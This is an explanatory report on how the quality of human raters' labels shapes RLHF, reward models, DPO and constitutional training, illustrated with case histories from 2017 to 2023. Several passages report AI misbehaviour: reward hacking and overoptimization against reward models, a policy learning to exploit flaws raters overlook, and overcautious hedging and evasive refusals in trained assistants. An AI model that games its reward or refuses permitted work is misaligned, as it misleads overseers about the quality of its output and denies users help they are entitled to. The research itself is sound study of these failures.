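# How the quality of human supervision affects RLHF, constitutional training, process supervision and reward models

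## How human judgements train a model, and what makes them good

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers apply it mostly to large language models, which have already learned to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This first stage, called pretraining, gives a model knowledge and fluency but does not teach it to answer a question and stop. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models completed the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, which had only been pretrained, continued with George W. Bush, then Jeb Bush, John McCain, an executive order and bits of calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through RLHF and related training, named George W. Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

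Nobody can write down a formula for what makes one reply better than another, so developers rely on the judgement of raters (also called labellers, annotators or contractors), who compare answers, mark them or write training material. Developers need to know whether this work is good enough because they can spend the next million dollars on better raters, better algorithms or a larger model, and the right choice depends on which of these is limiting the results.

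### The pipeline

In the best-known version of RLHF, OpenAI turned the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

First, raters wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, called demonstrations, and the model learned to imitate them. Next, raters ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 preference pairs, each with two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, the score. The third step used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The policy (the model in training) answered a prompt, the reward model scored the answer, and an algorithm called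 proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the policy to produce answers that scored higher. Raters preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

Raters do most of their work in the second step because comparing answers is easier than writing them. In the preference-data chapter of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls this one of the core intuitions behind the method. Lambert also cautions that the "chosen" answer is only better than the others shown, and all of them may be wrong.

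To get from choices to scores, the reward model needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 2.20 gives 90%, because the lead equals the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. Only the gap counts, so adding five points to both scores changes nothing.

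Training then adjusts the reward model to make this loss small, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.11 when the reward model scores the chosen answer 2.20 above the rejected one, and 2.30 when it scores it 2.20 below. The pull on the scores is nine times as strong in the second case, so a mislabelled pair pulls hardest on a reward model that had ranked the pair correctly. When nine labels in ten favour one answer, the nine weak pulls and the one strong pull balance once that answer scores 2.20 higher than the other.

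In the last step the policy does not simply chase the score. It maximizes the average of

r(answer) − β · log[π(answer) / π₀(answer)],

where π is the probability the policy gives an answer, π₀ is the probability the starting model gave it, and β sets the price of drifting away. (The average of the log term is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another.) Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it has seen, and an unrestrained policy collapses onto a few high-scoring replies. The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

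π(answer) ∝ π₀(answer) · exp(r(answer) / β).

So if two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by 2.20, the better one ends up nine times as likely at β = 1 and 81 times as likely at β = 0.5. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, rearranges this formula so that the policy's own probabilities serve as the scores, and trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its loss keeps the Bradley–Terry form, and wrong labels enter it the same way.

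### Four places where people enter

Comparing answers is the oldest of the four. Raters often record how strongly they prefer one answer on a scale of up to eight points, but Lambert notes that developers usually reduce this rating to a win or loss before training.

People can also write a set of principles, called a constitution, and leave a model to judge by it. The model's labels are called AI feedback. *Bridging the Gap*, a 2023 survey of feedback methods by Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, describes the aim of such work as minimizing the need for human intervention, though people still have to write the principles.

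In mathematics and other reasoning tasks, people can mark the individual steps of a solution, which is called process supervision. Outcome supervision judges only the final answer. Marking steps can catch mistakes that outcome supervision misses. When an outcome reward model is trained, every word of a solution that ends in the right answer is labelled "correct", including a mistake that a second mistake happened to cancel.

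Finally, people can write a rubric that splits "good" into separate criteria, such as whether an answer mentions a drug interaction. A language model acting as a judge (an LLM judge) then checks the answer against each one. Fernandes and colleagues describe similar, older work on text generation in which human raters scored fluency and relevance separately.

A human mistake spreads further in some of the four than in others. One careless comparison spoils one pair among tens of thousands. A badly worded principle affects every label that a model gives under it, and an item left out of a rubric is left out of every score the judge gives with that rubric. So when developers ask people to write and judge less, they depend more on each contribution people do make.

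### What "good" means

The quality of a label has several parts, and a project can be strong in one and weak in another. Accuracy means that the label picks the better answer, which researchers check against a gold label that they treat as correct. Consistency means that two raters, or one rater on two days, reach the same verdict, and it is usually measured by the agreement rate. In the InstructGPT project, the raters who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reports rates from 63% to 77% across three early projects. If all pairs were equally hard, 73% agreement would mean that each rater sided with the majority view about 84% of the time, but the majority could still be wrong.

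Accuracy depends on raters' expertise, time and tools. Raters paid per item have a reason to hurry, and attention fades over a shift. Casper and colleagues class the resulting mistakes as tractable, because slower work, better pay and checking reduce them. They class the problem as fundamental when a rater with all the information and plenty of time still cannot tell which answer is right. A fact-checking tool or a specialist may move some tasks out of that class, but how many would have to be measured.

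Coverage concerns which answers get labelled. A reward model trained on flawless labels for easy questions has learned little about hard ones, and the policy will drift towards kinds of answers that nobody labelled. Lambert reports that developers therefore work on the assumption that the best comparisons use answers from the current model or its close relatives, which means buying fresh labels repeatedly. A small contract costs about $500,000 over six weeks, and teams expect to discard much of the early batches. Casper and colleagues see a trade-off between the quantity and quality of labels, whatever the budget.

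The last part is agreement with what the developer, or the public, wants. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same skilled rater could rightly choose different answers under the two instructions. They also said that their method aligned the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their own raters and researchers. A single reward model gives each answer one score, so where groups of people differ, the score tends to reflect the larger group's preferences.

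### Errors that average out

Some labeling errors are random, equally likely in either direction. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) introduced the classic model of this kind of error, in which each label flips independently with a probability η below one half. Its example is a customs officer learning to recognize smugglers from past inspections, some of which had the wrong result.

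If the better of two answers should win 90% of comparisons but a quarter of the labels are flipped, it wins only 70%. That total combines the votes for it that were not flipped (0.90 × 0.75 = 0.675) and the votes against it that were (0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025). The log-odds fall from 2.20 to 0.85. The reward model still ranks the two answers correctly but learns a much weaker preference, and at β = 1 the policy makes the better answer 2.3 times as likely as the other instead of nine times.

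Someone who knows the flip rate can undo the shrinkage: (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.50 = 0.90. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) builds a correction of this kind into the DPO loss. The correction doesn't restore the information that the flips destroyed, and only more labels can replace it.

Flipped labels increase the number of labels needed to tell which answer is better, and the effect is easiest to see for a close pair, such as one whose better answer should win 55% of the time. With n labels, chance typically moves the observed share by about 0.5/√n, the standard error. Without flips, it takes 400 labels to put two standard errors between 55% and an even split. Flipping each label with probability η multiplies the five-point lead by (1 − 2η). Because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of n, the number of labels has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)²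 to make up for the smaller lead.

| Flip rate η | Observed win rate when the true rate is 90% | Log-odds | Labels needed for the 55% pair | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 400 | 1 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 625 | 1.6 |
| 25% | 70% | 0.85 | 1,600 | 4 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 10,000 | 25 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | no number suffices | – |

In theory, the same factor applies to training a whole policy. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proved, for a simplified, log-linear policy, that the error of their corrected policy is at most of the order of √(d/n) / (1 − 2η), where d is the number of parameters. Keeping that bound constant therefore takes 1/(1 − 2η)² times as much data.

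Spending more on labels can therefore make up for moderate random error, and experiments support this. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B with 25% of the labels randomized. The model scored 0.804 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models rank answers correctly. This was close to the result with clean labels. With every label randomized, it scored 0.532, about chance. Randomizing 25% of the labels is milder than flipping 25%, since some random labels are correct by chance. Ranking tests are also less sensitive to random errors, because these errors weaken the learned preferences without reversing them.

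Raters make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality, and *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) models errors that way instead of as uniform noise. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) likewise ties disagreement to complex or ambiguous prompts, with estimated error rates from under 2% to nearly 48% across four public datasets. Errors on close pairs can be less harmful than uniform noise, since confusing two nearly equal answers does little damage. But they are more harmful if the pair looks close only because the rater cannot see the flaw in one answer.

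### Errors that do not

Suppose one answer is correct but hesitant, the other is wrong but confident, and 60% of raters prefer the wrong one. This is a systematic error, so collecting more labels does not correct it. With 100 labels, the 60–40 split is two standard errors from even and might still be due to chance, but with 10,000 labels it is twenty standard errors away. The extra data only strengthens the evidence for the wrong ranking, and the gap between the reward model's scores settles at ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 in favour of the wrong answer.

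Optimization then amplifies the raters' modest majority preference for the wrong answer. At β = 1, the policy makes the wrong answer 1.5 times as likely as the right one. At β = 0.1, where the penalty for drifting is weaker, the wrong answer becomes 58 times as likely, so the policy almost always chooses it over the right one.

Angluin and Laird drew a related contrast between random errors and errors that an adversary chooses. Given enough examples, a learner can succeed when labels are flipped at random at any rate below one half. They cite a result from Kearns and Li that, for many problems, no algorithm can succeed against a malicious adversary once the share of errors reaches the error rate the learner hopes to achieve. A policy that learns which flaws ordinary raters overlook can make their errors more like those an adversary would choose, even though the raters are not adversaries.

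Raters can err in the same direction without consulting each other. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider how strain at work might cause this. If fatigue or distress scatters judgements evenly around a stable preference, the errors average out, but if it persistently tilts judgements one way, the tilt survives averaging even when every rater works independently. They offer this as a hypothesis to test and have not measured it. Checking whether raters agree would not reveal the tilt either, because raters who all choose the same wrong answer agree perfectly.

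Asking raters which of two answers is better can also introduce bias, because a comparison records which answer won but not by how much. Casper and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which raters always value one kind of answer at 1. Another kind is worth 10, but raters notice its value only 40% of the time and otherwise value it at 0. The first kind wins 60% of comparisons, even though the raters' own valuations of the second average 4.

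In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison, Wang and colleagues trained the same 13-billion-parameter model separately on each of 14 preference datasets. Two of the datasets came from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers vote between anonymous models. The model's safety score was 91.8 before this training. It fell to 67.3 with the 2023 Arena dataset, which had about 20,000 comparisons, and to 58.1 with the 2024 one, which had about 34,000. The team suggests that the volunteers generally preferred more toxic answers. Collecting more votes of that kind would not have restored the safety score.

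Systematic error matters most when it changes which answer the labels favour. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, a systematic shift in the labels, which the paper treats as a calibration error, left reward models about as good as before.

### The claim and its rivals

This report tests the claim that the quality of human input limits these methods, so that better input should give better models. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues take this view, calling the dependence on high-quality human preference data a bottleneck. Weng (2024) writes in *Thinking about High-Quality Human Data* that most task-specific labels come from people, and that machine learning researchers value good data but tend to prefer working on models.

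One rival explanation is that the limit lies in optimization. A reward model can learn the wrong lesson from correct labels, such as favoring long answers because the good answers in its training data happened to be long. A policy optimized heavily against that reward model can then score higher while doing the task worse, which is known as reward hacking. Casper and colleagues list such failures separately from failures of human feedback, and point out that a policy can perform badly in deployment even if every reward it saw in training was correct. On this view, better algorithms would help more than better raters would.

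The limit may instead lie in the base model, which pretraining produces. The formula for the best policy multiplies the starting model's probabilities, so an answer that the starting model would never give stays at zero probability, however highly raters would have scored it. Lambert describes later training as elicitation, meaning that it draws out abilities the model already has. In his example, the Allen Institute for AI raised its small OLMoE model's average benchmark score from 35 to 48 by revising only the later training. The base model was evidently not the limit at 35, though it may be at some higher score.

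The third rival explanation is the lack of checkable answers. When a program can compare a final answer with a known solution or run tests on code, it can supply a verifiable reward, and no rater has to judge each answer. If most progress comes from such tasks, the main obstacle was the lack of an answer key for advice, essays and research plans, rather than careless raters. Improving the raters would then be one of several ways to make up for that lack.

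The comparison by Ivison and colleagues bears on the first of these disputes. It found that preference data mattered far more than the algorithm. The starting model averaged 56.8 across their benchmarks. Training on different preference datasets produced averages from 51.5 to 61.0, while replacing DPO with PPO on the same data added 0.7 points on average. These results favour better labels but not human ones in particular, because the best dataset, UltraFeedback, was synthetic, with separate scores for each aspect of an answer, and the best human-labelled dataset reached only 58.1.

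It is also uncertain whether the labels made the difference, because the 14 datasets differed in prompts, answers and size as well as in who did the judging. Ivison and colleagues concluded that the quality of the preferences matters more than the quality of the answers being compared. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) instead emphasises the quality of the chosen answers. If that is right, a developer may gain more from improving the answers than from judging them more carefully. To isolate the raters' contribution, an experiment would need to change only the labels and keep the prompts, answers, base model and algorithm fixed.

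## 2017 to 2023: how the first RLHF projects managed their raters

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which brought human comparisons to modern neural networks, came close to such an experiment because its tasks had a built-in reward, such as the game score. The team trained policies to play Atari video games and to move simulated robots, but hid the reward from them and had raters compare short clips instead. In parallel runs, a program replaced the raters and always chose the clip with the higher true reward, so the team could see how much worse human labels were than perfect ones.

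Later projects trained language models, which have no built-in score. Their researchers had to learn by trial how to choose, instruct and check raters.

### Games and robots with a known score

The raters of 2017 needed little preparation. The team asked them to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it. For Pong, it told them to favour knocking the ball past the opponent's paddle and to mark down letting it past the policy's own. The raters then watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better clip, declared a tie or said they couldn't tell. They took three to five seconds on average to answer, and a training run used between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

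On the robotics tasks, each human label was worth between half and one of the program's labels. On most of the seven Atari games, human labels did as well as the program's or slightly worse, and 5,500 human labels often matched about 3,300 from the program. If random errors caused that whole difference, the error rate would be about 11%, by the factor 1/(1 − 2η)² from the previous section. The team suggested that the difference may also have come from inconsistency between raters and from their uneven pace of work, which could concentrate labels in a narrow range of game situations.

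In two tasks, human labels that departed from the gold labels trained a better policy. The instructions for a simulated robot called Ant asked raters to favour clips in which it stood upright, and this helped it learn to walk. In the racing game Enduro, a beginner almost never overtakes a car by chance, so the true score provides little to learn from. Raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the policy trained on their labels did better than one that the same algorithm trained on the score. In another game, Q*bert, the policy trained on human labels did not get past the first level, perhaps because such short clips of the game are confusing.

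Training could also fail when the labels were perfect. In one test, the program labelled clips only from the start of training, before the policy had any skill. The Pong policy then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless rallies. More accurate raters would not have prevented this, because the labels did not cover later play.

The comparison between human and program-generated labels has weaknesses. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, while the others average three or five runs, and one of the researchers labelled two of the robotics tasks. Still, it is the cleanest early evidence on label quality, and it suggests that hurried judgements increase the number of labels needed but seldom ruin the result. Extra labels were also cheap, since Christiano and colleagues estimated that five hours of labelling cost about $36 at the US minimum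 wage, compared with about $25 for the computing in an Atari run. But in these tasks a person could see within seconds which clip was better.

### Raters who rewarded copying

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text. They trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and raters hired through the data company Scale AI picked the best of four texts at a time.

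In the easier tasks, the model continued a passage from a book, either cheerfully or with vivid description. When the model was trained on 5,000 labels, raters preferred it to the original model 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Training on four times as many labels made almost no difference.

In summarization, by contrast, the policy trained on 60,000 labels mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences from the source, which made up 71% of the sentences in its summaries of Reddit posts and 98% in its summaries of news articles. Raters nevertheless preferred these summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. They also preferred the first three sentences of the source to the policy's summary 55% of the time for Reddit and 60% for news.

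The instructions had told raters to penalize inaccurate summaries but had not mentioned copying. A copied sentence is almost always true to its source, and spotting one takes far less time than checking a paraphrase. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters looked mainly for copying because it let them work quickly. Such a shortcut is a systematic error, so the extra labels only reinforced it.

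To catch poor work, Scale AI had a few trusted raters label a set of comparisons, then mixed the ones they agreed on into everyone's work as hidden tests. But the tests used summaries from the original model, and as the policy changed, its summaries looked less and less like those in the tests. Labels also went straight into training, so by the time the company identified a poor rater, the reward model might already have learned from that person's labels.

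The team worked this way because a policy trained with fresh labels on its own latest summaries beat one trained only on labels for the original model's summaries 64% of the time on Reddit and 65% on news. Fresh labels covered the policy's current output better, but their accuracy was harder to control. As a compromise, Ziegler and colleagues recommended that future projects collect labels in batches and check each batch before training on it.

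The researchers concluded that "the limiting factor in our experiments is data quality". Their agreement rates partly support this. On Reddit summaries, two researchers picked the same text out of four 61% of the time, two raters 46%, and a rater and a researcher only 38%. Raters who shared a shortcut would agree with each other more than with the researchers, as they did here. The evidence is weak, though, because the 38% has a margin of error of five points and the raters in the cheerfulness task showed the opposite pattern.

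The raters' preference for copied text was also partly sound, because a dull but accurate summary is better than a fluent but false one. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each source, they found the copying policy accurate on 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles. A model trained to imitate human-written summaries was accurate on only 8 and 19, often because it swapped names or merged unrelated sentences. The instructions were at least as much to blame for the copying as the raters were.

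One accident showed how little control the raters had over training. During an overnight run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy was rewarded for text that raters would score poorly. The instructions told raters to mark down sexually explicit text, and the policy learned to write nothing else. The raters kept receiving this text but could not stop the run, and the researchers were asleep. The team later wished for something like the cord that any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull to stop production.

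### Closer contact in 2020

Several of the same researchers tried summaries again the next year in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The team labelled many comparisons themselves and argued over their disagreements before writing the instructions. New raters went through paid training, where they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

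The work itself was slower. Before comparing two summaries, a rater wrote down what each seemed to mean without seeing the original post. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had read the post would miss. The team paid raters by the hour rather than per comparison, and collected labels in large batches. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could look for disagreements and discuss them in a chat room, in office hours or on video calls. They dismissed the weakest raters as the project went on.

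Agreement rates from the two projects are hard to compare directly, because two people choosing at random agree 25% of the time when they pick one text out of four, and 50% when they pick one out of two. The "above chance" columns below correct for this by subtracting the chance rate from the observed rate, then dividing by 100% minus the chance rate.

| Reddit summaries | 2019, one out of four | Above chance | 2020, one out of two | Above chance |
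|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers with each other | 61% | 48% | 73% | 46% |
| Raters with each other | 46% | 28% | 72% | 44% |
| Researchers with raters | 38% | 17% | 77% | 54% |

The researchers agreed with each other about equally well in both years, so the task had probably not become easier, but the raters' agreement with them rose. The 77% comes from the one set of comparisons that the researchers had labelled most heavily. Across all the training data, Stiennon and colleagues estimated 73%, which would still be 46% on the corrected scale. Researchers who had discussed a comparison agreed about 95% of the time. Some of that agreement must come from people giving way to each other, but it suggests that much ordinary disagreement arises because one person notices something the other doesn't.

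The policies improved as well. Raters preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. They preferred those of the team's best policy, with 6.7 billion parameters, about 65% of the time even after a correction for their greater length. Raters gave a perfect score of seven to 45% of that policy's summaries and 23% of the human-written ones.

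Much besides the raters had changed since 2019, so it is hard to tell how much of this was due to them. The models were up to nine times larger, the team had revised the algorithm, and the policy now started from a model trained to imitate human summaries. That last change may explain most of the drop in copying. When Ziegler and colleagues tried the same starting point in 2019, with raters from the same company, the share of copied sentences fell from 71% to 6% on Reddit and from 98% to 30% on news.

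Better evidence that the raters' judgement itself had improved comes from results that don't depend on any trained policy. In 2019, raters preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to its human-written summary 97% of the time. In 2020, summaries that only copied sentences from Reddit posts scored poorly. The team had filtered the posts and the human summaries more strictly by then, so the two results are not perfectly comparable, but filtering alone is unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

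On news articles the raters still preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summaries, and this time the researchers checked whether they were wrong. The raters had judged well, because the summaries meant to serve as the gold standard were poor. Among 143 judgements, the researchers found 20 in which a rater had favoured the opening sentences by at least three points on a seven-point scale. In 13 of the 20, the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. These summaries were highlights from news sites, often written for people who had already read the headline.

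The project also found that cleaner labels did not make a better reward model. Leaving out the raters who agreed least with the others brought no improvement. Low-confidence labels helped the reward model less than confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. A majority vote of three raters matched the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater, but the team usually bought one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons. Each doubling of the number of labels raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

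These results fit the distinction between random and systematic errors. Once training and dismissals had removed the raters with bad habits, the remaining mistakes were probably close to random, and labels with random errors are still useful. The tests don't show how the 2019 raters' labels would have affected the 2020 models, because nobody trained those models on them.

Good raters did not prevent overoptimization either. When Stiennon and colleagues pushed policies hard against an earlier version of the reward model, the summaries improved at first and then got worse, until higher scores went with summaries that people liked less. The team also could not say whether comparisons were the best use of their raters' time. The labels had taken thousands of hours, and the team could not spend as many again on having raters write good summaries for a model to imitate.

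### Two strategies in 2022

For InstructGPT, OpenAI needed raters who could judge almost any request that a customer might type, including offensive ones. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 people through the freelancing site Upwork and Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own decisions on each task. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, where the researchers looked for an average score of about six out of seven, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they could recognize offensive speech. The researchers then used their judgement to make the final selection. They kept the team small to stay in close touch with raters who worked on the project full time.

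The written instructions were detailed. For example, according to the instructions for the final evaluation, a good answer to a user who asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail rejects the premise, and "It's not totally clear" is misleading.

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

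The team also hired a second group of raters from the same companies without screening them, and used this group only to evaluate the models. These raters preferred InstructGPT about as strongly as the screened raters did, and they agreed with each other more often (77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6%). The agreement rates therefore give no evidence that screening helped. They don't show that the unscreened raters were better either, since people can agree on a wrong answer and the two groups may have judged comparisons of different difficulty. To measure the value of screening, the team would have had to train a second model on labels from the unscreened group.

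Another test asked whether the reward model had learned only the preferences of particular raters. The researchers divided the raters into five groups, trained on the labels of four and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, slightly below the 72.4% for raters whose labels were used in training. This suggests that raters within the team were largely interchangeable. How well such a team represents people outside it became a subject of debate in later years.

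Detailed instructions can cause problems that the screening of raters could not catch. Ouyang and colleagues had told raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and they suspect that this is why InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict it accurately and listed the factors involved. If they are right, raters caused the problem by following the instructions diligently. Because all raters receive the same instructions, a flaw in them biases all the labels in the same direction.

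Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach in the same year. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) did little to filter raters and let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, explains that raters saw two answers to a prompt and chose the more helpful one or, in a separate task, the more harmless one. In the second task, raters also tried to draw out harmful answers with their prompts.

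Anthropic avoided the need for some instructions by having raters judge helpfulness and harm separately. InstructGPT's raters had to weigh the two within a single ranking and needed rules for doing so, whereas at Anthropic the trade-off depended on how the company combined the two sets of labels. Bai and colleagues also retrained their reward models and policies about once a week on new labels, much as Ziegler and colleagues had advised after their trouble with instant label collection.

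Agreement suffered, with Anthropic's raters matching its researchers 63% of the time, the lowest figure in the range that Casper and colleagues reported. On the scale of the table above, that is 26% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, while InstructGPT's screened raters reached 45% among themselves. The training still improved the models on almost all of the language benchmarks the team tried, and it did not interfere with specialized training in programming or summarizing. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels was significantly more harmless than one trained on helpfulness labels alone.

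Both projects, one with loosely managed raters and one with closely managed raters, produced much better assistants than they had started with. RLHF can therefore succeed without carefully chosen raters. These results don't show which approach produces the better assistant, because the two companies used different base models, prompts, amounts of data and tests. Errors may also remain in particular kinds of answer despite the average gains, which is why later researchers audited Anthropic's published labels.

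### Fewer and better demonstrations

The quality of raters' work may matter more when they write answers than when they compare them. A reward model can average out a wrong comparison across many others, but a model trained to imitate written answers has no similar way to correct for a bad one. Stiennon and colleagues pointed out that imitation training pushes a model to reproduce all of its examples, including the bad ones, and treats an invented fact as no worse than an odd choice of synonym.

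InstructGPT was an early sign that a small dataset written for the purpose could beat a large one. Ouyang and colleagues trained one copy of the largest GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and another on about a million from T0, both public collections of language tasks. They compared each with a third copy trained only on their raters' demonstrations, which covered about 13,000 prompts. Raters preferred the FLAN model's answers to the third copy's only 30% of the time, and the T0 model's only 27%. The 13,000 figure overstates how much the raters wrote, because the researchers often made several training examples from one instruction.

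The team attributed this to the mix of tasks rather than to better writing. Public datasets favour tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and short factual questions, but these made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for. About 57% of requests were for brainstorming or open-ended writing. The raters' demonstrations may have done better than public datasets because they covered the right kinds of request, regardless of how well they were written.

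In 2023, two projects deliberately used small, carefully prepared sets of example answers. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes using one for the first stage of training Meta's chat models, before RLHF. LIMA, a model whose name stands for "less is more for alignment", was trained on such a set without any RLHF. Neither project isolated the effect of the writers' skill. A few examples can teach a model the form of a good reply but hardly any of the knowledge in it, which has to come from pretraining. Success with very few demonstrations is therefore also evidence for Lambert's view that later training mostly draws out what the base model can already do.

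## 2022 to 2026: constitutions, where people write the principles and models apply them

If InstructGPT hedged because its raters followed their instructions, the wording of those instructions mattered more than how careful any one rater was. Several developers have since made written instructions the main human contribution to training and left much of the judging to models. DeepMind took a step in this direction in 2022 by having human raters judge its chatbot Sparrow against specific rules.

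### Narrower questions for raters

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), Glaese, McAleese and colleagues wrote 23 short rules for Sparrow, a dialogue agent that answers questions, looks up facts on Google and shows its evidence. One rule is "Do not offer financial advice". They drew on research about harmful language and consulted an in-house legal expert on the rules about legal, financial and medical advice.

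Raters picked the best of several replies. In a separate task, they were given a single rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and recorded whether it did. One set of reward models learned to predict the preferences, another model learned to predict the violations, and Sparrow was trained against both. Sparrow broke the rule in 8% of the conversations where raters tried to make it do so.

The team also tested whether specific rules improve raters' judgements. Raters held 1,078 conversations with the untrained version, about half of them aimed at a specific rule and the rest at a general rule against harmful statements. Other raters then judged every conversation against both the specific rules and the general one. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.53 on whether the model had broken any specific rule and 0.37 on whether it had broken the general one. Some of the higher agreement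 may come from asking more questions about each conversation. But a reward model that checked one rule at a time also detected violations better than a general one, and needed less data.

Specific rules miss harms that their writers did not think of. In at least 19 of 566 conversations where raters tried to make the model break the general rule, they drew out a kind of harm that no specific rule covered. Training did not reduce violations of several rules, including those on medical advice, stereotypes and insults. To protect their raters' well-being, Glaese and colleagues had collected less data on these rules. They also suspected that many raters who chose between replies had never worked with the rules, and so picked replies that broke them.

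### One prompt through the loop

Three months after Sparrow, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* also used written rules but removed the human labels for harm. The researchers wrote its constitution in what they called an ad hoc way, with 16 principles for criticizing answers and another 16 for comparing them.

Suppose a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The starting model, trained with human feedback only to be helpful, recommends an app. The model then receives a stock instruction to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and writes that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may break the law. Next it receives an instruction to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new version advises against the hacking and warns of legal trouble. The model goes through four such rounds of critique and revision, each with a principle drawn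 at random.

The team ran 182,831 prompts through this loop and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the first revision usually removed most of the harm. With large models, asking for a revision without a criticism worked almost as well.

Next, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to the wifi question. Another model receives the conversation, both answers and a principle, for example to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers recorded the probability this judging model assigned to each answer, not just which one it chose. If it assigns 80% to the better refusal, the reward model learns to score that refusal ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 higher than the other. These probability labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones.

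The researchers also let the judging model write out its reasoning before it chose. This made it more accurate on test questions but also overconfident, with probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Policies trained on such labels gave more extreme answers, so the researchers kept every probability between 40% and 60%, which limits the gap in scores to 0.41.

Finally, the team trained one reward model on both the AI labels and 135,296 human helpfulness comparisons, then trained the policy against it as in ordinary RLHF.

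### What people still did

People wrote the principles, the worked examples given to the models, and 42,496 of the prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. They also supplied every helpfulness label. Crowdworkers judged the finished policies in more than 18,000 comparisons and rated the constitutional ones significantly more harmless than those trained on human harm labels, with little loss of helpfulness. The constitutional policies almost never evaded sensitive questions, whereas the others often replied that they couldn't answer.

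This comparison was biased against the human labels. In the earlier project, Anthropic had asked raters only to choose the more harmless answer, and they often chose evasive ones. For the new evaluation, the company told crowdworkers to prefer an answer that explained its objection over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The older policies had therefore been trained on labels collected under a different instruction from the one used to judge them. New human labels under the second instruction might have closed the gap, but the team did not collect any.

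The project better supports the claim that a constitution lets developers correct mistakes quickly. They can edit a sentence and run the model again instead of buying tens of thousands of new labels from human raters. When some policies were trained too long and began to scold users or tell them they were "valid, valued, and cared for", the researchers rewrote principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve.

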